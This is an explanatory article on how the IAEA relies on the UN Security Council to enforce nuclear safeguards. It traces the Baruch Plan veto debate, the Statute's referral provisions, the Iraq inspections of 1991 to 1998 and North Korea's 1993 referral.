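# The IAEA's dependence on the UN Security Council for enforcement

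## Why the IAEA can report violations but cannot punish them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, inspections and monitoring, together called safeguards, to check whether states have diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the Agency's 35-state Board of Governors can make a formal finding of non-compliance and report the case to the UN Security Council. This report, which diplomats usually call a referral, carries no penalty. Only the Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, and the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each hold a veto there.

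A decade before the IAEA existed, governments argued over whether to separate reporting violations from punishing them. The first American plan for international control of atomic energy would have abolished the Security Council veto over punishing violations.

### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow to set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which would design a system of control. The Soviet side accepted the American draft with one change, which made the Commission answerable to the Security Council in matters affecting security. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, this mattered because most members of the General Assembly, which decided by majority vote, were closer to Washington than to Moscow, whereas the Soviet Union could veto anything it disliked in the Council.

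The Acheson-Lilienthal report, the American blueprint of March 1946, proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. It left out enforcement because its drafters did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, as his negotiator, and Baruch kept most of the report's proposals but added punishment for violations.

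Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, in a speech that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces. States were to fix penalties in advance for a list of offences: illegal possession or use of a bomb, illegal possession or separation of bomb material, seizure of the authority's plants, wilful interference with its work, and dangerous projects without its licence. Baruch pointed out that the UN Charter allowed punishment only if all five great powers agreed. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, though he limited this demand to atomic matters. He thought there was no time for long debate, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

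Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later. He wanted a convention banning nuclear weapons first and enforcement measures later, and he wanted to keep the veto "in any circumstances", as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946).

On paper, the Soviet Union would accept both inspectors and sanctions, provided that both ran through the Security Council, where it had a veto. In July Gromyko told the Commission's control committee that the Soviet plan presupposed action by the Council, with sanctions if necessary, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, obtained Stalin's approval for permanent international control with special inspection bodies inside "the Security Council system", a phrase from the cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the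 Baruch Plan*. In a later debate, on record at the National Library of New Zealand, another Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, objected that an agency that punished by majority vote would stand outside the Council, and that the United States could always count on the majority.

An American concession on the veto would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policy without outside control.

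There was also a practical objection to removing the veto. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* argued at the time that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation is probably immoral enough to refuse punishment, whatever it has signed. Striking the veto from a treaty would have removed a legal obstacle, but it would not have given anyone the means to punish the Soviet Union or the United States short of war.

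The Commission adopted its report on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the proposed treaty would have banned any veto that protected a wilful violator, and the control authority would have reported serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The plan failed in the Security Council on 22 June 1948, when nine of the eleven members voted for a resolution backing it and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against. The Soviet vote was a veto, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The Council then agreed only to pass the Commission's reports to the General Assembly.

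### What the 1957 Statute kept

In December 1953, President Eisenhower revived the idea of an atomic agency in a much milder form. The new body would help states with peaceful nuclear technology and check that they did not use that help for military purposes, but it would not own the world's nuclear industry.

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, opened for signature on 26 October 1956 and came into force the next year. It requires the Board to report non-compliance to all members of the Agency, the Security Council and the General Assembly, nearly the same three audiences named in the 1946 report. The Statute omits the ban on vetoes and does not replace it. On enforcement, it is much closer to the Soviet position of 1946 than to Baruch's.

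### From the inspector to the Council

Article XII.C of the Statute lays down the route:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the Agency's staff.
2. The Director General transmits the report to the Board.
3. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred".
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
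5. If the state does not take full corrective action within a reasonable time, the Board may apply the Agency's own penalties.

Under Article XII.C as written, only the penalties in the last step depend on the state failing to correct the violation, so a prompt correction does not cancel the report. The General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, cannot block the report either. It approves the Agency's other reports to the UN, but Article V exempts those made under Article XII.C.

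Article III.B.4 provides a second way for a case to reach the Security Council. It requires the Agency to notify the Council when the Agency's work raises questions "within the competence of the Security Council", even if there has been no breach. The Board can also use the two articles together, as it did in June 2025, when it found Iran in non-compliance under Article XII.C and added that the case raised questions for the Council under Article III.B.4. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) summarises both findings.

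Article XII.C refers throughout to the "recipient State" because its drafters had in mind a country that had received a reactor or fuel through the Agency. The NPT, which came twelve years later, required safeguards on all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whoever had supplied it. The Agency therefore wrote a standard text for the new agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists cite by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

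Paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, covers urgent cases. If the Board of Governors decides that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that no nuclear material has been diverted, it can call on the state to take that action without delay, even if the state and the agency are in a formal dispute.

Paragraph 19 applies when the Board concludes that the Agency is "not able to verify" that all the material has stayed out of weapons and other explosive devices. The Board may then make the reports and take the other measures provided for in Article XII.C. It does not need proof that the state diverted any material, but it must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards give and allow the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. After that, the state cannot appeal. Paragraph 22 sends other disputes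 over the agreement to arbitration but excludes findings under paragraph 19, so a government cannot delay a referral by demanding a tribunal.

### An offence without a definition

Neither the Statute nor INFCIRC/153 defines non-compliance, and the word does not appear in INFCIRC/153 or the NPT. John Carlson, a safeguards specialist at a Vienna research centre, found this surprising in a system that had by then sent six states' cases to the Council. In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) proposed reading the term as a "material breach", which in treaty law means the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. Diversion is the obvious case, and refusal to cooperate is another because it leaves the Agency unable to verify anything.

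Carlson also explained why paragraph 19 requires so little. Its negotiators thought it unrealistic to expect inspectors ever to prove diversion, because a state would be very unlikely to leave a finished weapon for them to find. He suggested the balance of probabilities as the standard, meaning that the Board should be able to conclude that diversion is more likely than not.

The phrase "not able to verify" can mean that a state has blocked the inspectors, or that the inspectors have looked and still lack grounds to say that nothing is missing. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, pointed out this ambiguity in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. The first reading is much narrower. By his count, states had withheld cooperation in only three of the five non-compliance cases that had gone to the Council when he wrote.

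Without a definition, the Agency's staff used working criteria. Jenkins inferred from past practice that they asked whether the breach made the agreement unworkable or suggested actual or possible diversion, and whether anything pointed to an interest in weapons. Lesser breaches appeared only in an annual report, if they were reported at all.

### Does "shall report" leave a choice?

Article XII.C uses "shall" for every reporting step. Trevor Findlay, a scholar of nuclear verification, wrote in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (2016) that this word makes the steps legally binding. But paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 uses "may", and a government that would rather wait can cite this later text.

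Carlson thinks this misreads paragraph 19. He relies on a 1984 review of the negotiations, which says the drafters wanted to let the Board act even without a definitive finding. On this reading, "may" expands the Board's power but does not allow it to withhold a finding it has made. The evidence is decent but not ideal, because American participants wrote the review and, although experts from other delegations checked it, the official records remain unavailable.

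Jenkins argued that the Board has discretion before any duty to report arises, because it need report only the non-compliance that it "finds", and whether to find it is a judgement for a political body. He wrote that, in practice, Board members had asked whether a breach had implications for international peace and security, a test he traced to Article III.B.4. He added that the Statute sets no deadline for the report. The lack of a deadline allowed the Board to find Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and leave the referral to a later session.

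An international commission on non-proliferation had criticized this in 2009. It wanted the IAEA to keep to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Council, and it complained that the Board had delayed the Iran finding by about three years. Jenkins put the delay at under two years. His main answer was that the same governments instruct the delegates on both the Board and the Council, and that flexibility in Vienna gives diplomacy time to work. That is a good reason to want the Board to have discretion, but it does not establish that the text grants it.

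Carlson and Jenkins disagree less than their dispute over one verb suggests. Both hold that a breach must be serious enough to concern the Council before it counts as non-compliance. They differ on whether to write that threshold down. Carlson wants member states to reach a common understanding of it, while Jenkins feared that a definition would give reluctant governments an excuse whenever a dangerous case fell just outside it.

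The text supports Carlson on the narrow point that the Board must report to the Council after it finds a breach. But it sets no deadline, so the Board can easily delay. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025, but reporting the breach took a separate resolution, as The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* notes, and the Board did not pass it until September 2026.

The Director General also has some latitude. In 2003, Washington pressed for the word "non-compliance", France, Germany and Britain opposed it, and Mohamed ElBaradei asked the Agency's lawyers for advice. Findlay reports that they concluded ElBaradei could decide whether and when to report non-compliance to the Board, and whether to use the word at all. He wrote of "breaches" instead. The lawyers saw no difference in meaning, but the choice mattered politically because the Bush administration was counting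 on the term "non-compliance" to trigger a referral.

### How many votes a referral needs

The Board can refer a case to the Security Council by a simple majority of those present and voting. Article VI.E of the Statute requires a two-thirds majority only for the Agency's budget and any further questions the Board chooses to add, and a simple majority decides everything else. Some commentary on the Iran case in 2026 wrongly put the threshold for a referral at two-thirds of the Board.

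The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, in a version with amendments up to February 1989, list the questions that require a two-thirds majority, including the budget, the appointment of the Director General, the reopening of a settled proposal and changes to the rules themselves. Findings of non-compliance and referrals to the Security Council are not on the list. Abstentions do not count as votes, and a tie defeats the proposal.

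The September 2026 referral would have passed under either a simple-majority or a two-thirds rule, so it cannot settle which one applies. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran UN Security Council* (2026), 23 members voted for it, three voted against, and eight abstained. With 26 valid votes, a simple majority required 14 and a two-thirds majority required 18.

The Board seeks consensus, a practice diplomats call the "spirit of Vienna", before resorting to a formal vote. Findlay found that when the Board did vote on findings of non-compliance, support declined from case to case. His possible explanations included a widening split between Western and non-aligned states and evidence so technical that abstaining felt safer. He also noted that the Board may prefer to keep a case rather than refer it to the Security Council, because the Council is unpredictable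 and subject to the veto.

### The Agency's own penalties

The Statute gives the IAEA some limited measures of its own. Under Article XII.C, the Board may cut or suspend assistance that the Agency or a member is providing, and may call for the return of materials and equipment. Article XII.A.7 also lets the Agency withdraw what it or a member has supplied for a project. Under Article XIX.B, a state that has "persistently violated" the Statute or its agreements may be suspended from the privileges and rights of membership. The Board can only recommend suspension, which the General Conference decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

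These penalties suit the agency Eisenhower had in mind, which would supply reactors and fuel and could ask for them back. They are weak against a state that has built its own enrichment plant from its own designs or black-market parts, since it has little to return. A suspended state loses its vote and its say at the Agency but keeps its uranium. The Agency also cannot take equipment back by force, so a "call for the return" of equipment depends on the offender's cooperation or on pressure from other governments. The Board has used these powers very rarely.

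### What the Council can do, and when it cannot

Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives the Security Council the enforcement powers that the Agency lacks. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as trade embargoes, asset freezes and the breaking of diplomatic relations, or authorise military action under Article 42. UN members are legally bound to carry out such decisions. The Council can also give inspectors rights that no safeguards agreement contains.

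A resolution of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. By long practice an abstention is not a veto, so a permanent member can let a resolution pass without endorsing it. Even with all five in favour, the sponsors need votes from four of the ten elected members. If two of the five abstain, they need six. Procedural decisions, such as whether to put an item on the agenda, also need nine votes, but permanent members cannot veto them. The Council can therefore debate a referral even if a permanent member objects, although it cannot then impose anything.

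The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on measures under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto measures against itself or a state it wishes to protect.

The IAEA Board and the Security Council can reach opposite results on the same facts. In September 2026 Russia and China voted against referring Iran and lost, because each has only one of the Board's 35 votes. In the Council, either country could veto a sanctions resolution that the other fourteen members supported. Neither the UN Charter nor the IAEA Statute requires the Council to act on a referral, or even to respond to it.

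## Inspections in Iraq under Council orders, 1991 to 1998

The Security Council acted on Iraq before the IAEA's Board had referred anything to it. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition authorized by the Council drove it out early the next year. The Council then made nuclear disarmament a term of the ceasefire and told the Agency to carry it out. The Agency's inspectors had been working under those terms for two months when the Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July 1991.

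### What ordinary safeguards had missed

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. Israel had bombed one reactor there, Osirak, in 1981. Leslie Thorne, who had served as a chief inspector in Iraq, wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the visits covered two other research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about the rest, but the Agency had no hard information.

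In practice the inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared, and Iraq had left nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium undeclared. It had bought some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted some from its own phosphate ore. It was also building plants to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

Some of the cheating took place in a reactor that inspectors had regular access to, which makes it harder to excuse than the hidden plants. Iraqi scientists put undeclared uranium fuel into the reactor and separated about three grams of plutonium, as the French governor told the IAEA Board in September 1991. Iraq called the amount insignificant, and a bomb does need kilograms. The German governor replied that the Agency might well have exempted so small a quantity if Iraq had reported it.

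The most urgent danger came from material that Iraq had declared. According to ExportControls.info, Iraq began a crash programme after invading Kuwait to make a weapon from the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Programs* estimated in 1998 that this could have yielded one or two bombs, in 1991 at the earliest. Without the war, the slower enrichment programme would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s.

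The six months between inspections left Iraq time to divert nuclear material to a weapon. Hansard (1991) records that when a member of the British Parliament asked about this gap in April 1991, the minister answered that the Agency could request a special inspection if it had reason to suspect diversion. He also said that Britain had repeatedly expressed concern about a covert Iraqi programme. But a special inspection depends on someone telling the Agency where to look, and on the state then letting inspectors in.

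### What resolution 687 ordered

The Council adopted the ceasefire terms under Chapter VII on 3 April 1991. No permanent member opposed them, though Cuba voted against and Ecuador and Yemen abstained, according to UN Security Council records.

Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. On the nuclear side, it had to:

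- renounce nuclear weapons, the material for them and any facility for making either;
- declare everything of this kind that it had within 15 days;
- place its weapons-usable material under the IAEA's exclusive control for removal;
- accept immediate inspections, the destruction of forbidden items and long-term monitoring.

The Agency had 45 days to plan the destruction and, once the Council approved the plan, another 45 to carry it out.

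These rights went far beyond those in a safeguards agreement. In Iraq the inspectors could search places that the government had never declared, and cut up or remove what they found there. The Council also barred Iraq from enriching uranium even for peaceful purposes, which the NPT allows.

Iraq also risked more than a referral to the Security Council when it blocked inspectors. It was already under a near-total trade embargo, and obstruction put its ceasefire at risk.

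The resolution tied the end of the ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, to "Council agreement" that Iraq had completed all its disarmament tasks. That agreement required a Council decision, so any permanent member could block it with a veto. The veto, which usually shields a violator from new penalties, could therefore keep existing ones in place, and Iraq could not end them by satisfying the inspectors alone.

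### Two inspectorates

The Council assigned nuclear weapons to the IAEA, and chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles to a new United Nations Special Commission, known as UNSCOM. The IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, set up an Action Team on 15 April under Maurizio Zifferero, an Italian professor on the Agency's senior staff. The team began with Zifferero, three other senior professionals and two clerks, and had no budget. For each mission it borrowed safeguards inspectors from the Agency and weapons and enrichment experts from governments.

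The Agency's Board did not vote on whether to accept the job. On 6 May Blix told the Board that the Agency's agreement with the United Nations required cooperation when the Council acted under Chapter VII, according to the chronology in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991).

The Agency was responsible for the nuclear findings, but only UNSCOM, a separate body in New York, could designate undeclared sites for inspection, including nuclear ones. UNSCOM also gave the Action Team aircraft, logistics and information. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 715 (1991)*, adopted unanimously in October 1991, confirmed this arrangement for the long-term monitoring that was to follow.

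### How the enrichment programme came to light

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April, said that it had nothing to declare. Nine days later it listed some material and facilities.

The Agency's first team of 35 reached Tuwaitha in mid-May and found every important building bombed. It located most of the safeguarded fuel, some of which Iraqi staff had buried in farmland during the air raids. But someone had removed equipment from the wrecked buildings, burned records and, in one area, scattered debris from elsewhere to hide traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets that did not match that description.

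The explanation came from national intelligence. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left. The discs were the powerful magnets that machines called calutrons use to sort uranium isotopes by mass. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya for signs of this method, known as electromagnetic separation, which the United States had dropped in the 1940s as inefficient.

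In late June a second team went to look for the calutron equipment. Guards at a military camp at Abu Ghraib kept the inspectors out for three days, and the equipment was gone when they got in. On 28 June the team arrived unannounced at another camp, at Falluja. While officials argued at the front gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with calutron parts. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of Agency reports by the Federation of American Scientists.

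The Council sent Blix and two senior UN officials to Baghdad. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large programme that had explored several enrichment methods and had made the most progress with calutrons. The Tarmiya plant was to have had 90 separators at full size, according to a United Nations report on the next inspection.

### The Board's finding and resolution 707

On 18 July the Board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported the breach to the Council under Article XII.C. China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had jointly tabled the draft resolution, which is in the IAEA's records. Australia's governor called the breach the first deliberate violation in the history of the NPT. The United Nations' *Nota del Secretario General* (1991) shows that the UN Secretary-General sent the finding to Council members the next day. The Board made a second finding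 on 13 September, after the plutonium came to light, as Blix told the Council in an IAEA statement that October.

The Board's referral was still useful, although the Council was already dealing with the case. The Soviet governor said that the Board's July resolution gave the Council the basis for its own ruling that Iraq had broken the NPT. The Council made that ruling on 15 August in *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)*. It also demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, equipment or record, and full disclosure of all Iraq's weapons programmes. It declared Iraq in "material breach" of the ceasefire terms and ordered it to stop all nuclear work except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

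At the Board's September meeting, Canada's governor cautioned against treating this as a model. In his view, the Council had agreed because Iraq was the aggressor in a war it had just lost, and the Council might have less authority when a future violation occurred. His explanation fits the order of events. The Council imposed the embargo over Kuwait in August 1990, eight months before it ordered any nuclear inspection, and the coalition fought the war before anyone outside Iraq knew the scale of the enrichment programme.

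### Four days in a car park

The hardest test of the new powers came in September 1991, when an Agency team acting on intelligence entered two buildings in central Baghdad that housed the headquarters of the bomb project, code-named Petrochemical Project 3. The Iraqis had carelessly left many documents behind.

On 23 September Iraqi officials took most of the papers from the inspectors by force and kept them for about six hours. Iraq later admitted that it had used the time to remove all the papers that came from the group designing the weapon. The next day the inspectors refused to give up a second set of documents, and the Iraqis would not let them drive away with it. The team stayed in the car park until 28 September, while television crews broadcast the scene around the world.

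The President of the Security Council responded on 24 September that only UNSCOM could judge which documents, sites and materials were open to inspection. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq released the team with its papers after a presidential statement threatening enforcement action by Council members. In the same days, Iraq also gave way in a separate dispute over UNSCOM's right to fly its own helicopters.

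One of the rescued documents was a progress report on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium until it detonates. It described calculations of the implosion and work on firing systems and the neutron source that starts the chain reaction. Iraq had denied any weapons research until then. It admitted to some on 14 October and conceded a week later that its Al Atheer complex served the bomb project.

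The threat worked quickly because it needed no new resolution and because the same countries had bombed Iraq that winter. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, Iraq would have kept the documents while the Board debated a referral. Even so, Iraq managed to remove the papers it most wanted to hide within six hours.

### What the inspectors removed and destroyed

The teams began destroying equipment in October 1991. They crushed centrifuge rotors in a press and cut up the calutron magnets with a plasma torch that Iraqi engineers had built for the job. They disabled the shielded cells for handling radioactive material by cutting the controls and pouring in cement. Thorne found it paradoxical that Iraqi staff cooperated completely once Baghdad had decided to end a particular deception.

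| Item | Amount or date |
|---|---|
| Factory and laboratory floor space blown up | more than 50,000 square metres |
| Equipment destroyed or disabled | more than 1,900 items |
| Special alloys destroyed or disabled | 600 tons |
| Fresh and lightly used reactor fuel flown out | three shipments, November 1991 to June 1992 |
| Spent reactor fuel flown out | two shipments, December 1993 to February 1994 |

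By October 1997 the Action Team had run 30 inspection campaigns, with about 500 site visits and more than 5,000 person-days of work, according to the IAEA's *Bulletin*. Inspectors working on Iraq's missile and biological weapons programmes destroyed or oversaw the destruction of 57 banned missiles, 69 launchers and the whole Al-Hakam biological weapons plant, according to the FAS digest.

From August 1994, the Agency also had inspectors living in Iraq (IAEA, 1995). In six months of 1997, they made 250 visits to some 90 places, 11 of them new to the Agency, and gave no notice of most of the monitoring visits (IAEA, 1997).

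Despite this access, the inspectors missed important things. They learned of the crash programme only after Hussein Kamel, the general who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, fled the country in August 1995. Iraq then released a large amount of information it had withheld, much of it about centrifuges and the bomb's explosive package. In four years of searching, the inspectors had been much better at finding factories than plans. Their failure did less harm than it might have, because Iraq no longer had the uranium for the crash programme by the time they learned of it. The Agency had flown the last of the reactor fuel out of the country 18 months before Kamel fled.

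The Agency ended with what it called a "technically coherent picture". It saw no sign that Iraq had built a weapon or made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material, and it saw no remaining capacity to produce a useful amount. It also warned that finding no sign of something does not prove its absence. The Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group cited in the FAS digest, was less satisfied and in 1998 listed open questions about bomb design, missing components and leftover uranium.

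### Rivalry, intelligence and spying

The split mandate caused friction. Thorne remarked with some pride that the Agency's inspectors already knew one another, while UNSCOM's missile and chemical teams had to start from nothing and took longer to begin work. UNSCOM also chose which sites to inspect and could send the Agency on fruitless trips. In February 1992 a team visited several UNSCOM-designated sites, including that of an alleged underground plutonium reactor, and found no evidence of nuclear work.

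By 1998 UNSCOM and the IAEA had different views of Iraq's nuclear weapons work. Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector who resigned that August, had pursued intelligence that Iraq was hiding three implosion-type nuclear weapons. A Washington Institute account warned that such leads quickly went out of date because Iraq changed its methods of concealment every 30 days. The IAEA had found no sign of a finished weapon. Its finding and Ritter's intelligence could both be right only if the devices lacked their nuclear cores.

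Both inspectorates depended on national intelligence, which had led them to the calutrons and to the Baghdad archive. UNSCOM accepted information from any UN member, including Israel. That was reasonable for a body hunting concealed weapons, but it gave Iraq an argument against the inspections. In November 1997 Iraq complained to the UN Security Council that Americans led an UNSCOM expert group and made up 44 percent of its members. Much earlier, in the Council's debate on resolution 715, the monitoring plan had been described as "a new type of occupation".

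The spying charge turned out to have substance. In January 1999, after the inspections had ended, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who then headed UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone. Iraq's record of deception makes its claims about the inspectors' motives unreliable. But eavesdropping on a government's security services has uses besides disarmament, and the reports made it much harder to present UNSCOM as a neutral arm of the Council.

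### The end of the inspections

The Security Council's pressure had weakened well before then. When Iraq kept UNSCOM out of sites in 1996, the Council called this a "clear violation" of earlier resolutions and again demanded access. In the autumn of 1997 Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American inspectors out, and the IAEA's staff were also away for 23 days. After returning, they carried out more than 40 inspections and judged it "highly unlikely" that Iraq had done forbidden nuclear work during their absence, according to the United Nations' *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities* (1997).

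Iraq had by then lost much of its reason to cooperate. The Agency's nuclear findings were increasingly favourable, but the export ban could end only when the Council agreed that every file was complete, and UNSCOM still had serious questions about chemical and biological weapons. In a 1997 letter in the United Nations archives, Iraq accused UNSCOM of "deliberate prolongation". The complaint was self-serving, since Iraq's concealment had caused much of the delay, but it did point to a weakness in the Council's terms, which offered no partial relief for completing the nuclear file.

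Iraq suspended cooperation with new inspections in August 1998 and stopped working with UNSCOM altogether at the end of October. It backed down in November under threat of air strikes. In mid-December Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams, while Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, reported that Iraq had given his inspectors the cooperation they needed.

Butler withdrew his staff on 16 December, and the Agency's inspectors left too. American and British forces began four days of bombing that night. The Council had not voted for the strikes. Washington and London cited its earlier resolutions as justification, and Russia and China objected. Inspectors stayed out of Iraq until late 2002. Until then the Agency studied satellite images, which it later called "no substitute for on-site inspections".

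## North Korea's referral in 1993 and the bilateral deal that followed

When the IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, the Council had no ceasefire to enforce and no embargo already in place, unlike in Iraq's case. China, a permanent member that had fought on North Korea's side in the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, could also veto any sanctions.

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union made membership a condition for selling it power reactors, which never arrived. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but it took more than six years. For part of that time it refused to sign unless the United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea. The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, a few months after South Korea's president announced that the weapons were gone.

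### Two gloves that did not match

North Korea sent the Agency its first declaration on 4 May 1992. Until then, according to Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997), the Agency had officially known only of a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly. The declaration added a five-megawatt reactor that North Korea had built itself, two much larger reactors under construction, and a "Radiochemical Laboratory" at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. The laboratory was a nearly finished reprocessing plant, designed to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. One of the unfinished reactors, rated at 50 megawatts and due in 1995, could have made enough plutonium each year for five to ten warheads.

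North Korea also showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated this from damaged fuel rods in a single run in 1990, and had otherwise separated only a few grams in an experiment in the 1970s. The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste.

Such samples can contradict a government's account. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of the heavier plutonium isotopes it contains. After separation, one of those isotopes decays into americium at a known rate. A laboratory can therefore estimate how long the fuel was in the reactor and when someone separated the plutonium. Waste from the same run should fit the same history.

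By July 1992 the IAEA had found that the plutonium was inconsistent with the history North Korea had given for its fuel, and that the plutonium and the waste were inconsistent with each other, according to its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Hans Blix, the Director General, told the Council that the plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match", in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch meant that there had to be other plutonium and other waste that the IAEA had not seen. The analyses indicated several reprocessing runs, but they could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

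North Korea offered an innocent explanation in a document circulated by the United Nations (1995). It claimed that its scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank, and that the inspectors had conceded they might have miscalculated. Old solution in the tank could explain why the waste did not match the plutonium, but not why the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel it came from.

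### The hidden waste sites

Settling the matter required finding the rest of the waste. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is far harder to hide.

The United States gave the Agency satellite pictures of two undeclared sites at Yongbyon. Agency officials had visited one of them, a building near the reprocessing plant, in September 1992. Their hosts told them that it had one storey, and they saw only military equipment inside. Pictures taken during construction showed a lower level that landscaping had since hidden, and its layout suggested a waste store. At the other site, North Koreans had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees. That site's layout closely resembled that of the waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

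Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. On 9 February 1993, after that failed, he formally requested a special inspection. A British minister had cited this power two years earlier as the remedy for suspected cheating in Iraq, but the Agency had never used it to inspect an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both sites were military and that the Agency had no right to act on intelligence from a hostile country.

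Later that month the Board viewed the satellite pictures in closed session. According to the Belfer Center's *Proliferation Alert!*, this was the first time anyone had shared American intelligence with the Board, and North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fake. On 25 February the Board endorsed Blix's request without a vote and told him to report back within a month.

North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise as its reason for not receiving inspectors. On 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT. The treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and North Korea cited the exercise and the Agency's alleged bias as such events. Blix answered that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until the notice expired on 12 June, so the Board had until then to act under the agreement.

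### The referral and resolution 825

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Council by 28 votes to two. China and Libya voted against, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained. The Board cited the Agency's inability to verify North Korea's material and did not claim to have proved diversion. Carlson cites the case as evidence that the ban on diversion covers material a state has never declared, since otherwise a government could escape the ban by declaring nothing.

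The Council responded a week later with a mild statement from its president. It did not adopt a resolution until 11 May, when resolution 825 passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining (UN Security Council, 1993). The Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement. It also urged other governments to encourage North Korea to respond positively, and left open further action if necessary.

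The resolution imposed no sanctions and did not order North Korea to comply. China opposed a demand for compliance and abstained only after the wording was softened to a call for it. The Independent reported that South Korea also opposed sanctions, although it welcomed the vote as a sign that the North could no longer rely on Beijing. *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* (Whitaker, 1993) quoted a senior Western diplomat who wanted to give countries with influence in Pyongyang time to use it. North Korea warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

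Fischer judged the Council harshly for this, and the Council's own earlier declaration supports his judgment. In January 1992 its members said they would take "appropriate measures" whenever the Agency notified them of a violation, and the Agency did so fifteen months later.

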